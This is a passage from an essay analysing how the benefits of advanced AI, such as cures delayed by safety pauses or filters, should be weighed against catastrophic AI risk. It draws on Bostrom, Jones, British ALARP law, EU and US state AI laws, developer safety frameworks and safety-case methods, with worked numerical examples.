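On these assumptions, a pause in training today gains less safety than a pause of the same length before launch. But the rates of progress are assumed, not measured, and the advice depends on developers being able to stop at the last moment. Bostrom says that the leading developer's advantage is only a few months, which is too short for the 16-month pause unless rivals also stop. Rushing towards a pause that never happens would add risk without gaining the safety of a pause. An early pause could also be dangerous, because chips and algorithms might continue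 to improve during it and cause a sudden jump in ability when it ended.

People alive today would also have more reason to wait if the ordinary death rate fell. If medical advances made without superintelligence cut it to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause in one scenario with a 50 per cent initial risk would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom thinks near-ready AI is more likely to raise the death rate, for instance through new weapons. He does not estimate how likely such medical advances are.

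### Adding the disproportion factor

Bostrom counts a year of life lost to AI the same as a year lost to disease, and does not consider the gross disproportion test. The extension below is not his. It multiplies the years of life lost in a catastrophe by the disproportion factor k. In his formula, this replaces p₀ with k × p₀, so the wait grows by

**ln(k) ÷ r**

In the worked example, a k of 10 lengthens the wait by 2.303 ÷ 0.223, or about 10.3 years, so the launch comes after 13.5 years at a risk of about 1 per cent. A k of 2 lengthens the wait by about 3.1 years, and the risk at launch is 4.9 per cent. These increases assume that waiting is already worthwhile at k = 1. If it is not, k adds less time.

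At the present death rate, about 640 million people would die during the extra 10.3 years. The extra wait would lower the risk by 8.8 percentage points, preventing about 700 million expected deaths from AI. So even if AI could have prevented all the deaths from delay, the extra wait as a whole would save slightly more lives than it lost. This is another consequence of the model's high death rate. With a lower rate, the best wait at k = 1 would already be longer.

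The extension above gives extra weight to the loss of all 1,400 years. HSE's baseline is the present situation, in which people can expect another 40 years. The other 1,360 years are a benefit they do not yet have. If k is meant to protect people from losing what they already have, it should multiply only the 40. A k of 10 then adds about one year to the wait.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Risk at launch, k = 1 | k = 10 on all 1,400 years | k = 10 on the ordinary 40 years |
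|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.7% | 77% |
| 1% | 69% | 6.9% | 55% |
| 10% | 19% | 1.9% | 15% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

The last column fits HSE's baseline better, and k has little effect there because the promised benefit is so large. Its effect is much larger when the benefit is modest. If AI would add only 20 years to the average life, applying a k of 10 to the ordinary 40 years would lower the acceptable risk in the choice between now and never from 33 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

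### Money and longer lives

*The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, begins with gains in wealth rather than health. In its main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but creates a 1 per cent chance each year that everyone dies, and society decides how long to use it. Jones initially values a year of life at six times a person's annual consumption. Using AI is worthwhile while the growth rate is higher than the yearly risk multiplied by this value. At first that product is 6 per cent, below the 10 per cent growth rate, so society should use AI. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, staying alive matters more to people as they grow richer, and they should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

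How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to them. If each doubling of consumption improves their lives by the same amount, they should use AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and the total risk would have reached 33 per cent. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and the total risk would be about 4 per cent. In the second case, even unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth, so it would not justify a one-time risk above 1 in 7.

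Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI also makes them live longer, because the value of extra years does not shrink as the value of extra money does. If AI cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent and people discounted the future at 1 per cent, the value of their remaining lives would rise by a third. They would then break even at a one-time risk of 25 per cent, even without any gain in wealth. Most of the case for accepting a high risk therefore rests on AI's medical benefits, for which the evidence is still thin.

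In a 2025 follow-up paper, Jones asked how much society should spend on making AI safer. He pointed out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its national income during the COVID-19 pandemic to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. In most versions of his model, spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile, even for people who don't care about future generations.

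Such spending could also reduce the harm from delay. If it made the risk in Bostrom's worked example fall by 50 per cent a year instead of 20, the best wait would shorten from 3.2 to 2.6 years and the risk at launch would fall from 9.8 to 3.4 per cent. Expected deaths from both the wait and the launch would fall. The only sacrifice would be money, which is the kind the gross disproportion test was designed for.

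### The 97 per cent figure

Several critics have treated 97 per cent as the risk that Bostrom finds acceptable. He has replied that the calculation only identifies when launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. His timing model supports this reply, because launching at anything like that risk is never the best choice in the model unless research makes almost no progress.

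The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis sometimes favours immediate launch even at a risk of 95 per cent. In the basic timing model, this is true only when safety research achieves nothing. Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of giving himself a "deniability clause", since he can disown any reckless conclusion as just a consequence of the person-affecting view. That is partly fair. Bostrom states the paper's limits in its title and introduction, but in the abstract he describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting", which goes beyond a claim about life expectancy. He has conceded that people may well quote the paper loosely.

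Another objection is to the use of averages. Bostrom notes that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The calculation would then approve a launch certain to kill 95 per cent of people at random, because the survivors' 1,400 years would still raise the average from 40 years to 70. Most people would find this abhorrent. Yet such a launch is arguably better than one with a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answers that killing people by lottery would leave some far worse off than others, and that it may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. But a developer that launches a system it believes to be very dangerous is doing more than allowing progress.

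### Future people and children

Haggstrom finds it strange that Bostrom, a philosopher known for defending future generations, leaves them out, and holds him responsible for publishing this analysis before one that includes them. Bostrom replies that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct. He considers it one part of a more complicated morality, and thinks it useful to work out what each part implies. He had planned to cover extinction risk in the same paper, but left it for future work that he says might never get done.

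Even a little concern for future people changes the answer considerably. In the worked example, if people alive today would give up a tenth of their expected years to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait about 11 years instead of 3.2. The risk at launch would then fall from 9.8 to 1.7 per cent.

Living people also have wishes about what happens after their deaths, and those wishes count on a person-affecting view too. Bostrom considers grandparents who would accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and suggests that younger people's concern for their elders roughly cancels this out. His argument covers only affection between people now living, not a wish for humanity to continue, which Haggstrom says he has. Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes, but says they belong in an analysis of extinction risk.

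People also differ in how much they would gain. If AI added 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left would gain from an immediate launch at any risk below 67 per cent, while a child with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22 per cent. Bostrom notes that giving priority to the worst-off would usually favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. A view on which everyone deserves about 70 good years, and years beyond that matter much less, would favour children and a later launch. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because people might value extra years far more if they were healthy.

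### Is 1,400 years a reasonable assumption?

Raising the figure of 1,400 years, which some critics consider arbitrary, would hardly change the timing. If people lived for a million years after a launch, the wait in the worked example would shorten only from 3.2 to 3.1 years. Lowering the figure has a larger effect, lengthening the wait to 5.4 years if people lived for 100 years and to 8 years if they lived for 60. Someone who doubts that ageing would be cured should therefore wait longer, but not indefinitely.

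A more serious problem is the assumption that everyone receives the treatment. If only half of humanity did, the average after a successful launch would still be 720 years, and launching would raise average life expectancy at any risk below 94 per cent. The other half would face the same risk of death without any benefit. The average hides this loss, as it would in a factory where one group of workers faced a danger and another received the bonus.

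### People who do not want the gamble

Haggstrom argues that most people would not even entertain the question of what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, let alone accept a risk of 20 or 95 per cent. He considers it paternalistic to assume that they misunderstand their own interests. Some people do not want to live for centuries. Others object to changing the world so drastically, or want to live in one they understand. Bostrom responds to the last concern by arguing that most people already use devices they cannot explain, and that AI could explain things better.

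Bostrom's reply does not address people who understand the offer and still refuse it. A good surgeon will not operate on a patient who declines, even if the operation would raise the patient's life expectancy. Bostrom says that the patient presumably makes the final decision in his analogy too, and that analysing the choice is useful whoever makes it. He also expects that the actual decision about AI will not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process. He is probably right, but that is also a reason to worry about who will use his numbers. Haggstrom points out that the paper does not discuss consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement might be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

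A majority vote would still leave out children, who have the most to lose from an early launch if the promised gain is modest.

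## How do current AI safety rules take account of benefits?

Governments and AI developers currently decide what risk from AI is acceptable, without having asked the world's population. Governments do this through laws on advanced AI, and developers through safety policies they write for themselves. Few of these rules let a developer refuse a safeguard because it would hold back benefits. But most let the developer judge how much risk is acceptable, and the developer can consider benefits in that judgment without telling anyone.

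### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 9, on managing the risks of high-risk systems, does not yet apply. While negotiating Article 9, EU institutions disagreed about whether benefits should count.

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares drafts of the Act. The European Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which did not let them consider a measure's cost or any loss of usefulness it might cause. The Commission took the phrase from the EU's rules on medical devices, but left out their explanation that manufacturers must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". The European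 Parliament proposed that providers weigh safety measures against the potential benefits of the system.

The final Act leaves out Parliament's wording on benefits. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design as far as is "technically feasible", and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". Technical feasibility is a stricter standard than reasonable practicability, because a firm cannot use cost as a reason for not doing something its engineers are able to do. But the Act does not define "acceptable", and the provider makes the first judgement. A provider could therefore accept a risk because of the system's benefits, which the Act neither encourages nor forbids.

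The Act refers to benefits more explicitly when a public authority makes the decision. Article 7 requires the Commission to consider "the magnitude and likelihood of benefit" to individuals and society before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk list. Under Article 46, a national authority may let a provider put a system into use before the system's checks are complete, for exceptional reasons that include protecting life and health. The Act also exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research. This resembles the division of work HSE described for nuclear power, where Parliament weighed the benefits and the operator had to control the risk.

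### The code for general-purpose models

The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms specific to such models. Article 56 requires their measures to be proportionate to the risks. A provider can therefore argue that a measure is excessive for a small risk, but the wording does not clearly cover a measure that is excessive because it delays a cure.

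The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but *Article 55* requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

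Signatories write a safety framework that describes and justifies their criteria for accepting a systemic risk. If a risk fails the criteria, they add safeguards and assess it again. They must also leave a safety margin for testing errors and for people getting round the safeguards. Signatories therefore set and apply their own standard, and the Commission's AI Office reviews the result.

The code comes closest to recognising lost cures in a recital, one of the opening statements that guide how to read it. The recital encourages targeted methods, such as "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and accepts that they take more technical effort. It would support Anthropic's decision to replace its broad biology filter with a more precise one. But it does not allow a developer to go without a safeguard, and if only a crude filter is ready, the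 developer still has to show that the risk is acceptable.

Another recital invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The code has no matching provision for uncertain benefits, so a developer that followed it closely would have a reason to guard against a speculative danger but no similar reason to pursue a possible cure. Steel's consistency requirement would count against this difference in treatment if delaying a cure could itself lead to serious harm.

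### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, to publish a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks and how they review their safeguards before deploying a model. Catastrophic risks are roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn of damage in a single incident.

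The law does not require developers to reduce risk to any particular level, so they need no defence based on lost benefits. Its legislative findings mention advances in medicine and wildfire forecasting, but only as reasons to value AI in general.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought it could curtail innovation that serves the public good. He did take account of benefits, but in deciding whether the bill should become law.

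New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned deploying any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts usually consider how useful an activity is when deciding whether its risk is unreasonable, as the House of Lords did in Tomlinson, so a developer could have argued that its model would save lives. The final version, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and drops the ban, along with the wording under which a court might have compared the harm a model could cause with the harm it could prevent.

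### What the developers promise

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that some developers' frameworks make "limited reference to cost–benefit considerations". Meta's 2025 framework paired each risk assessment with a benefit assessment, and Anthropic weighed risks and benefits when it set the deployment standards in its 2025 policy. But most frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, which apply even when the same capability would help doctors.

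The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An internal group advises on whether safeguards meet this standard, and the company's leaders decide. "Sufficiently" leaves room for judgement, but the framework has no ratio or procedure for comparing the risk with the benefits a safeguard blocks.

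Google makes the clearest statement about benefits, in its general AI principles rather than in Google DeepMind's safety framework. In 2018 it promised that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if "the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this a very vague risk threshold. Google kept the word "substantially" when it rewrote its principles in 2025.

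This promise has the same form as the gross disproportion test with lives on both sides. A developer that follows it may release a system only if D is greater than k × A, with some k above 1. If releasing a model early would prevent 3.1 million deaths from disease but lead to 800,000 deaths from AI, the ratio is a little under 4. Google would have to decide whether that is "substantial", and outsiders cannot tell from the principle how it would do so.

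### Anthropic's change of policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the required safeguards were ready. But under the same policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same level without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the danger would then be small. It would have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate.

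Anthropic had earlier dropped a promise in its original policy to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer noted in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. A pause costs more for a developer that has not planned for it, which makes it easier for that developer to call the cost disproportionate. HSE avoids rewarding firms for poor preparation by expecting them to fit safety work into planned maintenance.

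Version 3 removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now commits to a delay only if it has a significant lead over its competitors, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

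Anthropic's main stated reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not have helped anyone. Anthropic also cited political resistance to regulation, doubt about when a model has crossed a threshold, and the need for safeguards that no single company could provide.

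Lost benefits had a smaller part in the explanation. Anthropic said that a careful developer that fell behind would be less able to do safety research and serve the public, but this concerns its own ability to do good, which it would lose to rivals. It did not claim that patients would die because of a pause, and it did not estimate D.

### What rivals do to the calculation

Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google DeepMind has suggested that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them.

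Competition alone does not make a safeguard disproportionate. If a rival will release a similar model anyway, holding back prevents fewer deaths from AI but also delays fewer cures. If both effects shrink by nine-tenths, the ratio between them stays the same. Only the developer's loss of business grows, and that loss hardly affects the result when lives are at stake on this scale.

Anthropic's argument also depends on the claim that its presence at the frontier makes AI safer. If that is true, a pause by Anthropic alone could increase the expected deaths from AI. A would then be negative, and the test could not require the pause even if D were zero. But any developer can claim to be the careful one, and its rivals are unlikely to agree. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects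 the others to.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how the total danger from AI could grow gradually without anyone having to justify it. Many developers measure "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to some baseline, and some use a competitor's model as the baseline. Each release might then add only a little to a rising total. If ten successive models each raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but the yearly chance would have risen by a full percentage point. A regulator that applied the gross disproportion test to each release separately would miss this increase unless it also limited the total.

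### The price of slowing down

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei responded to competition by asking rivals to slow down together. None of his three proposals provides a way to weigh the benefits that a slowdown would postpone. His 2024 essay on the "compressed 21st century" could be used to roughly estimate the value of those benefits, although he did not use it that way.

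In that essay he thought AI might reduce deaths from cancer by 95 per cent or more. Cancer kills nearly 10 million people a year, so reaching that point a year late would mean about 9.2 million more deaths, or 8.3 million after allowing for the progress medicine would make without AI. These figures assume the benefits are certain and nobody makes up the lost time. If cancer is the only benefit counted, a one-year slowdown would have to lower the chance that everyone dies by about 0.1 percentage points to prevent as many deaths as it caused.

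Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. If extinction made up a tenth of that chance, or 2.5 percentage points, the slowdown would have to remove about a twenty-fifth of the extinction risk to be justified. Amodei can therefore consistently believe that AI would save millions of lives a year and that a slowdown is justified. Someone who accepts his medical predictions but puts the risk of extinction at one in 10,000 should oppose a one-year slowdown.

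American officials have mostly focused their arguments on who will lead in AI, and President Trump objected to a slowdown because of China. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

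This argument is strongest against a slowdown by one country, for the same reason that a pause by one company may achieve little. It is weaker against a slowdown that China joins, which is what Amodei wants. The officials treat losing leadership as bad in itself, much as the Ministry of Defence counts lost capability when it assesses its own equipment. To compare that loss with deaths from AI, they need to explain what harm would follow and how likely it is, which a slogan about winning does not do.

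### Proposals to import the British standard

Four works recommend or discuss reasonable practicability, or something close to it, as a standard for AI. They treat lost benefits very differently.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino give benefits the most direct role. Their "reasonableness" standard comes from negligence law, so providers would consider how a precaution affects the usefulness of the activity as well as what it costs. In an example they borrow from guidance on medical devices, a manufacturer could make an electrical surgical tool safer by reducing its power until it no longer worked, but that would not be a sensible precaution. Similarly, a safeguard that made an AI system worse at catching medical errors would harm patients, and the provider should count that harm.

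They also cite medical devices as an example of what happens when a rule excludes such costs. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" like ALARP, and a later edition ruled out economic considerations. Certification bodies complained that they no longer knew how far manufacturers had to reduce risk. Some consultants told their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. An AI developer forbidden to mention lost benefits might do the same, and the regulator would then be unable to check its figures.

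Their standard would also keep a system off the market if its benefits were small and its remaining risk large, even after the provider had done everything feasible. But their examples are mostly of products that work less well or cost more, and the standard is harder to apply to a cure that does not exist yet. They accept that commercial providers have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of lower costs, and they want regulators and affected people to have a say.

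Koessler and colleagues would instead count benefits when a regulator sets the limit on acceptable risk, and not again when a company checks a model against that limit. The regulator can set a higher limit for a technology with greater benefits. Above a certain level of risk, ALARP also applies, and they describe the cost it considers as money, time or effort. They think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set the limits, because companies can impose the risk on others.

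This arrangement stops a company from producing a large estimate of future cures whenever a model fails a test, but it leaves a gap. A regulator might allow a higher risk because AI will help to develop vaccines, and a company might then install a filter that blocks vaccine research. The public would bear the higher risk without the benefit that justified it. The filter may cost the company very little, so the regulator would have to consider its effect on research as well as its price.

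Koessler and colleagues also weaken the separation themselves. They would let estimates of AI risk inform decisions but not settle them, because the estimates are unreliable. A company could find that one of its capability thresholds allows too much risk and still keep the threshold because the capability has "substantial benefits". Benefits would then influence the decision twice, and the company itself would judge them the second time.

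Koessler and colleagues describe a method from shipping that regulators could try to use to measure benefits. It estimates the benefit of an activity from company revenue and sets an acceptable number of deaths in proportion. They point out that revenue would miss much of the value of scientific discoveries. Revenue could also overstate benefits, since an AI companion that kept lonely people online for hours might earn more than a system that found a cheap malaria drug.

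*Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses ALARP to decide when a developer may stop reducing risk, but its discussion of the principle does not mention benefits forgone. The duty holder, which it calls the "risk owner", may deploy a system once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In its example, a developer cannot remove everything a model learns from its training data about biological and chemical weapons, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further safeguards. The refusal training makes the model more inclined to flatter its users, a transferred risk that the developer may accept. The same training also makes the model refuse some requests from vaccine researchers, but the example leaves out this side effect.

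*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists ALARP as an established technique but does not recommend a way to apply it to AI. It calls cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited" to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because the method struggles with effects on the public good. Lost cures are one such effect, so the criticism applies to estimates of D as well as estimates of harm. The paper lists how to trade off competing objectives as an open problem. It suggests that developers, decision theorists, ethicists and safety experts work on this problem, and does not list regulators or patients.

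The definition of risk also affects whether a rule counts lost benefits. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, treats risk as the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety standard that *Open Problems* mainly follows, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. Under the Guide 51 definition, a missed cure is a risk only if someone classes it as a harm that the safeguard causes.

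### A rule for halting

Collman and colleagues propose a simpler rule in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The essay gives their own views, not the institute's. They say a developer should estimate the total risk its approach poses to society and halt "any approach whose estimated risk exceeds expected benefits".

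Read literally, this is more permissive than the gross disproportion test, because it gives a death caused by AI the same weight as a death that AI could prevent (a k of 1). Its supporters are nonetheless among the people most worried about AI. They do not need a larger factor because they expect the risk to be enormous. They believe that disaster would be the most likely outcome if anyone built superintelligence at the present level of understanding, and they suspect that an honest estimate of the risk would be unacceptable "whether or not upsides are taken into account".

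The halting rule also applies to a whole approach, not to each safeguard. Suppose that a project would prevent 10 million deaths and cause 8 million. The rule would allow it. But if a two-week test would halve the danger, the delay would cause 240,000 deaths, on the higher illustrative figure, and the test would prevent 4 million. The gross disproportion test would require the two-week test, and so would giving equal weight to deaths prevented and deaths caused. A regulator could therefore use the halting rule as an upper limit, but would still need a separate duty to make the permitted project safer.

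Collman and colleagues reviewed five company frameworks from 2023 to 2025 and found that none had a process for assigning probabilities to risks. They want estimates that cover both known and unknown dangers, even if the numbers are partly guesses. Their rule would also need an estimate of benefits. A developer's estimate of benefits deserves at least as much suspicion as its estimate of risks, since it would have a commercial reason to understate the risks and overstate the benefits.

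## How could a safety case test a claim that a safeguard costs too much?

A developer that rejects a safeguard because it would delay cures is making a factual claim, and a reviewer could test it much like a claim that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, an argument that it meets them, supporting evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. An independent reviewer examines the case before it goes to whoever decides on release. The system is presumed unsafe unless the developer shows otherwise.

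Under British law, a firm that refuses a safeguard bears the same burden. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, reduces the gross disproportion test to two questions: what more could the operator do to lower the risk, and why shouldn't it? A firm that cites lost cures is answering the second question, so its answer needs the same four parts as the rest of the safety case.

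Safety cases for advanced AI have mostly focused on dangerous abilities and left out benefits. The template in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) includes them, with separate arguments for the good a system does, the harm it avoids, and whether both are distributed fairly among the people affected. A developer using it has to justify the trade-offs and show that no group bears only risk.

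One example is a satellite that detects wildfires. Missing a fire is a hazard, but so is a false alarm, because it sends firefighters to the wrong place. The system must therefore find at least 95 per cent of the active fires in its images and raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. A biology filter could have two similar limits, one for dangerous requests it lets through and one for harmless requests it refuses. The reviewer could then check the lost research against the second limit.

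### Name the safeguard and its alternatives

A reviewer can't assess a safeguard described only as "a pause" or "a biology filter". The reviewer needs to know which model the safeguard covers, which users it affects, how long it lasts and what would end it. The danger and the benefit must also cover the same activity. Under the Office of Rail and Road's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2022), a precaution that is worth its cost on one machine does not become too expensive because the firm owns many similar machines. Likewise, a developer should not weigh every disease AI might cure against the danger from one model's answers about viruses.

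The reviewer then asks whether a narrower measure would keep the benefit. The developer could give vetted researchers the full model, or offer a specialised tool that designs parts of a vaccine but gives no advice on growing a pathogen. HSE does not let a firm use cost-benefit analysis to avoid recognised good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. If strong biology filters became good practice, the same rule would require any replacement to be clearly at least as effective.

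People can also check the cases that a model flags as suspicious. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* compares three ways of examining X-ray images of welds. An inspector can check every image at £350 each, a model can decide alone, or the model can pass an image to the inspector only when it detects one of the more serious defects. In a test on 246 images, the model missed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 welds with gas pores. If cracks were the only defect, the mixed method would be the best choice once more than about 87 per cent of the welds were sound.

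Most biology requests are harmless too, so human review of refused requests could be cheap compared with the loss it avoids. If a filter wrongly stops 100,000 requests a year and an expert can review each one for £350, the reviews cost £35m a year, about the value of preventing 26 deaths at HSE's 2003 figure. A developer that claims its filter leads to thousands of deaths should be willing to pay for these reviews before it asks to remove the filter.

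Removing a safeguard already in use is harder to justify than declining a new one. Under ORR's guidance, removal is usually acceptable only if circumstances or the understanding of the hazard have changed, or if the cost of continuing is clearly grossly disproportionate. The cost condition gives a developer a ground for removal that HSE's examples did not, although the cost ORR has in mind is the firm's own money, time and effort.

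### Count only the delay the safeguard causes

HSE accepts only costs that are necessary for the safety measure and result from it alone. A developer could not count the weeks it spent preparing an advertising campaign as a cost of a hold, or claim six months of delay for tests that need four. It should also subtract any savings, such as the cost of a later withdrawal that it avoided because the hold allowed engineers to fix faults.

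HSE expects firms to fit safety work into planned maintenance, and a firm that rejects a measure mainly because of lost production must show that doing the work in stages, or during a planned shutdown, would not change the result. For AI, the equivalent of this scheduling is to start tests on unfinished versions of the model.

Testing during training can greatly reduce the deaths from delay by shortening the hold. The six-month hold from earlier sections prevents 800,000 expected deaths from AI (A) and, on the higher estimate, causes 3.1 million deaths from delay (D), so the ratio D ÷ A is about 3.9. If the developer can do two months of the testing during training, the hold lasts four months, D falls to about 2.1 million and the ratio to 2.6. The developer should therefore base its claim on the four-month hold. The reviewer must also check whether tests on an unfinished model would miss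 dangers that appear only in the final one, since that would lower A.

### Hold both sides to the same evidence

A safety case must use the same assumptions about a system's abilities, including any forecast of future models, to estimate both D and A. A developer that expects its model to design new medicines within a few years cannot also assume that the model would be little help to somebody designing a pathogen. The same rule applies to a reviewer who worries about AI, because a model too weak to help with a vaccine is probably less dangerous as well.

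The reviewer should also ask for equally detailed evidence of the danger and the benefits. For the danger, a developer can provide test results and reports from outside experts who tried to misuse the model. For the benefits, it could name the diseases it expects to affect and say which projects the safeguard has stopped, how many scientists found a way around it, and what scientists would have done without AI. If it can offer only a general prediction that AI will transform medicine, the reviewer should give that no more weight than a general prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe.

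Failing to find a harm is also weak evidence that there is none. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI safety cases that treat a system as safe because tests before release found nothing wrong. In aviation, engineers justify an aircraft by their decisions throughout its design as well as by tests. The same caution applies to deaths from delay, which are hard to see.

### Vary the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing one or more inputs to see whether the answer changes. HSE particularly expects it from a firm that uses a calculation to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable.

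HSE's margin of a factor of 3 or more for uncertain inputs makes it much harder to justify refusing a safeguard. With a disproportion factor (k) of 10, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 11 proves very little, because a firm that uses its best estimates needs a ratio above 30 to make a convincing case.

HSE designed this margin for comparing money with safety, and it works only against the firm. With lives on both sides, a margin that favoured one side would be another k. The reviewer could instead apply it in both directions. If D is more than three times A, the numbers support refusing the safeguard. If D is less than a third of A, they support requiring it. Between those limits they do not settle the question, so the test avoids the contradiction of requiring both courses.

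Caution at every step can also distort the result. The UK government's nuclear guidance, *Ways of Working* (2025), warns that safety margins can accumulate across an assessment until it gives little indication of the actual risk of harm. The same can happen with benefits. If a developer doubles each of three inputs to D, its estimate becomes eight times as large, although each change may look reasonable. It is better to start with best estimates and then vary them openly.

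The formula also needs checking. Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), an outside review of Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, found that the company's tool for level crossings added savings to the safety benefit. The rail industry's guidance subtracts them from the cost, as HSE does. Suppose a measure costs £6m, saves £2m in maintenance and has a £1m safety benefit. Network Rail's method gives 6 ÷ 3, or 2, while the industry's gives 4 ÷ 1, or 4. With k at 3, the company would have to adopt the measure under its own method but could refuse it under the industry's. Arup reported that Network Rail had developed a new tool closer to the industry guidance.

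### Two cases under four rules

The choice of rule matters only in some cases. The figures in the two cases below are illustrative, since nobody has measured most of them.

The first case is a filter that refuses 1 per cent of harmless biology requests. Without it, there is a 0.2 per cent chance each year that somebody uses the model to start a pandemic that kills 50 million people. The filter halves that chance, so A is 50,000 a year. If scientists find a way round nine in ten of the refusals, AI would eventually prevent 10 per cent of deaths, and there is an even chance that the benefits arrive, then D is about 3,100.

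The other case is the six-month hold. Without it, the system has a 0.015 per cent chance of killing everyone in its first year. Tests during the hold would catch two-thirds of systems that would do this, so A is 800,000. D is either 310,000 or 3.1 million.

The four rules are:

- **Ignore society's benefits.** Only the developer's own costs count, as in HSE's checklist.
- **Count lives evenly.** The safeguard is required if A is greater than D.
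- **Apply k to AI deaths.** The developer may refuse only if D is more than ten times A.
- **Set a risk limit first.** The safeguard is required if the risk without it exceeds HSE's guideline for the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for each person. Below the limit, lives count evenly.

| Rule | Filter | Hold, D = 310,000 | Hold, D = 3.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore society's benefits | Keep | Hold | Hold |
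| Count lives evenly | Keep | Hold | Release |
| Apply k = 10 to AI deaths | Keep | Hold | Hold |
| Risk limit first | Keep | Hold | Hold |

Under all four rules, the filter stays, and this result is fairly robust. If scientists could not work around any of the refusals, D would rise to 31,000, still below 50,000. Under the even count, the filter would go only if the benefits were also certain to arrive, which would raise D to 62,000.

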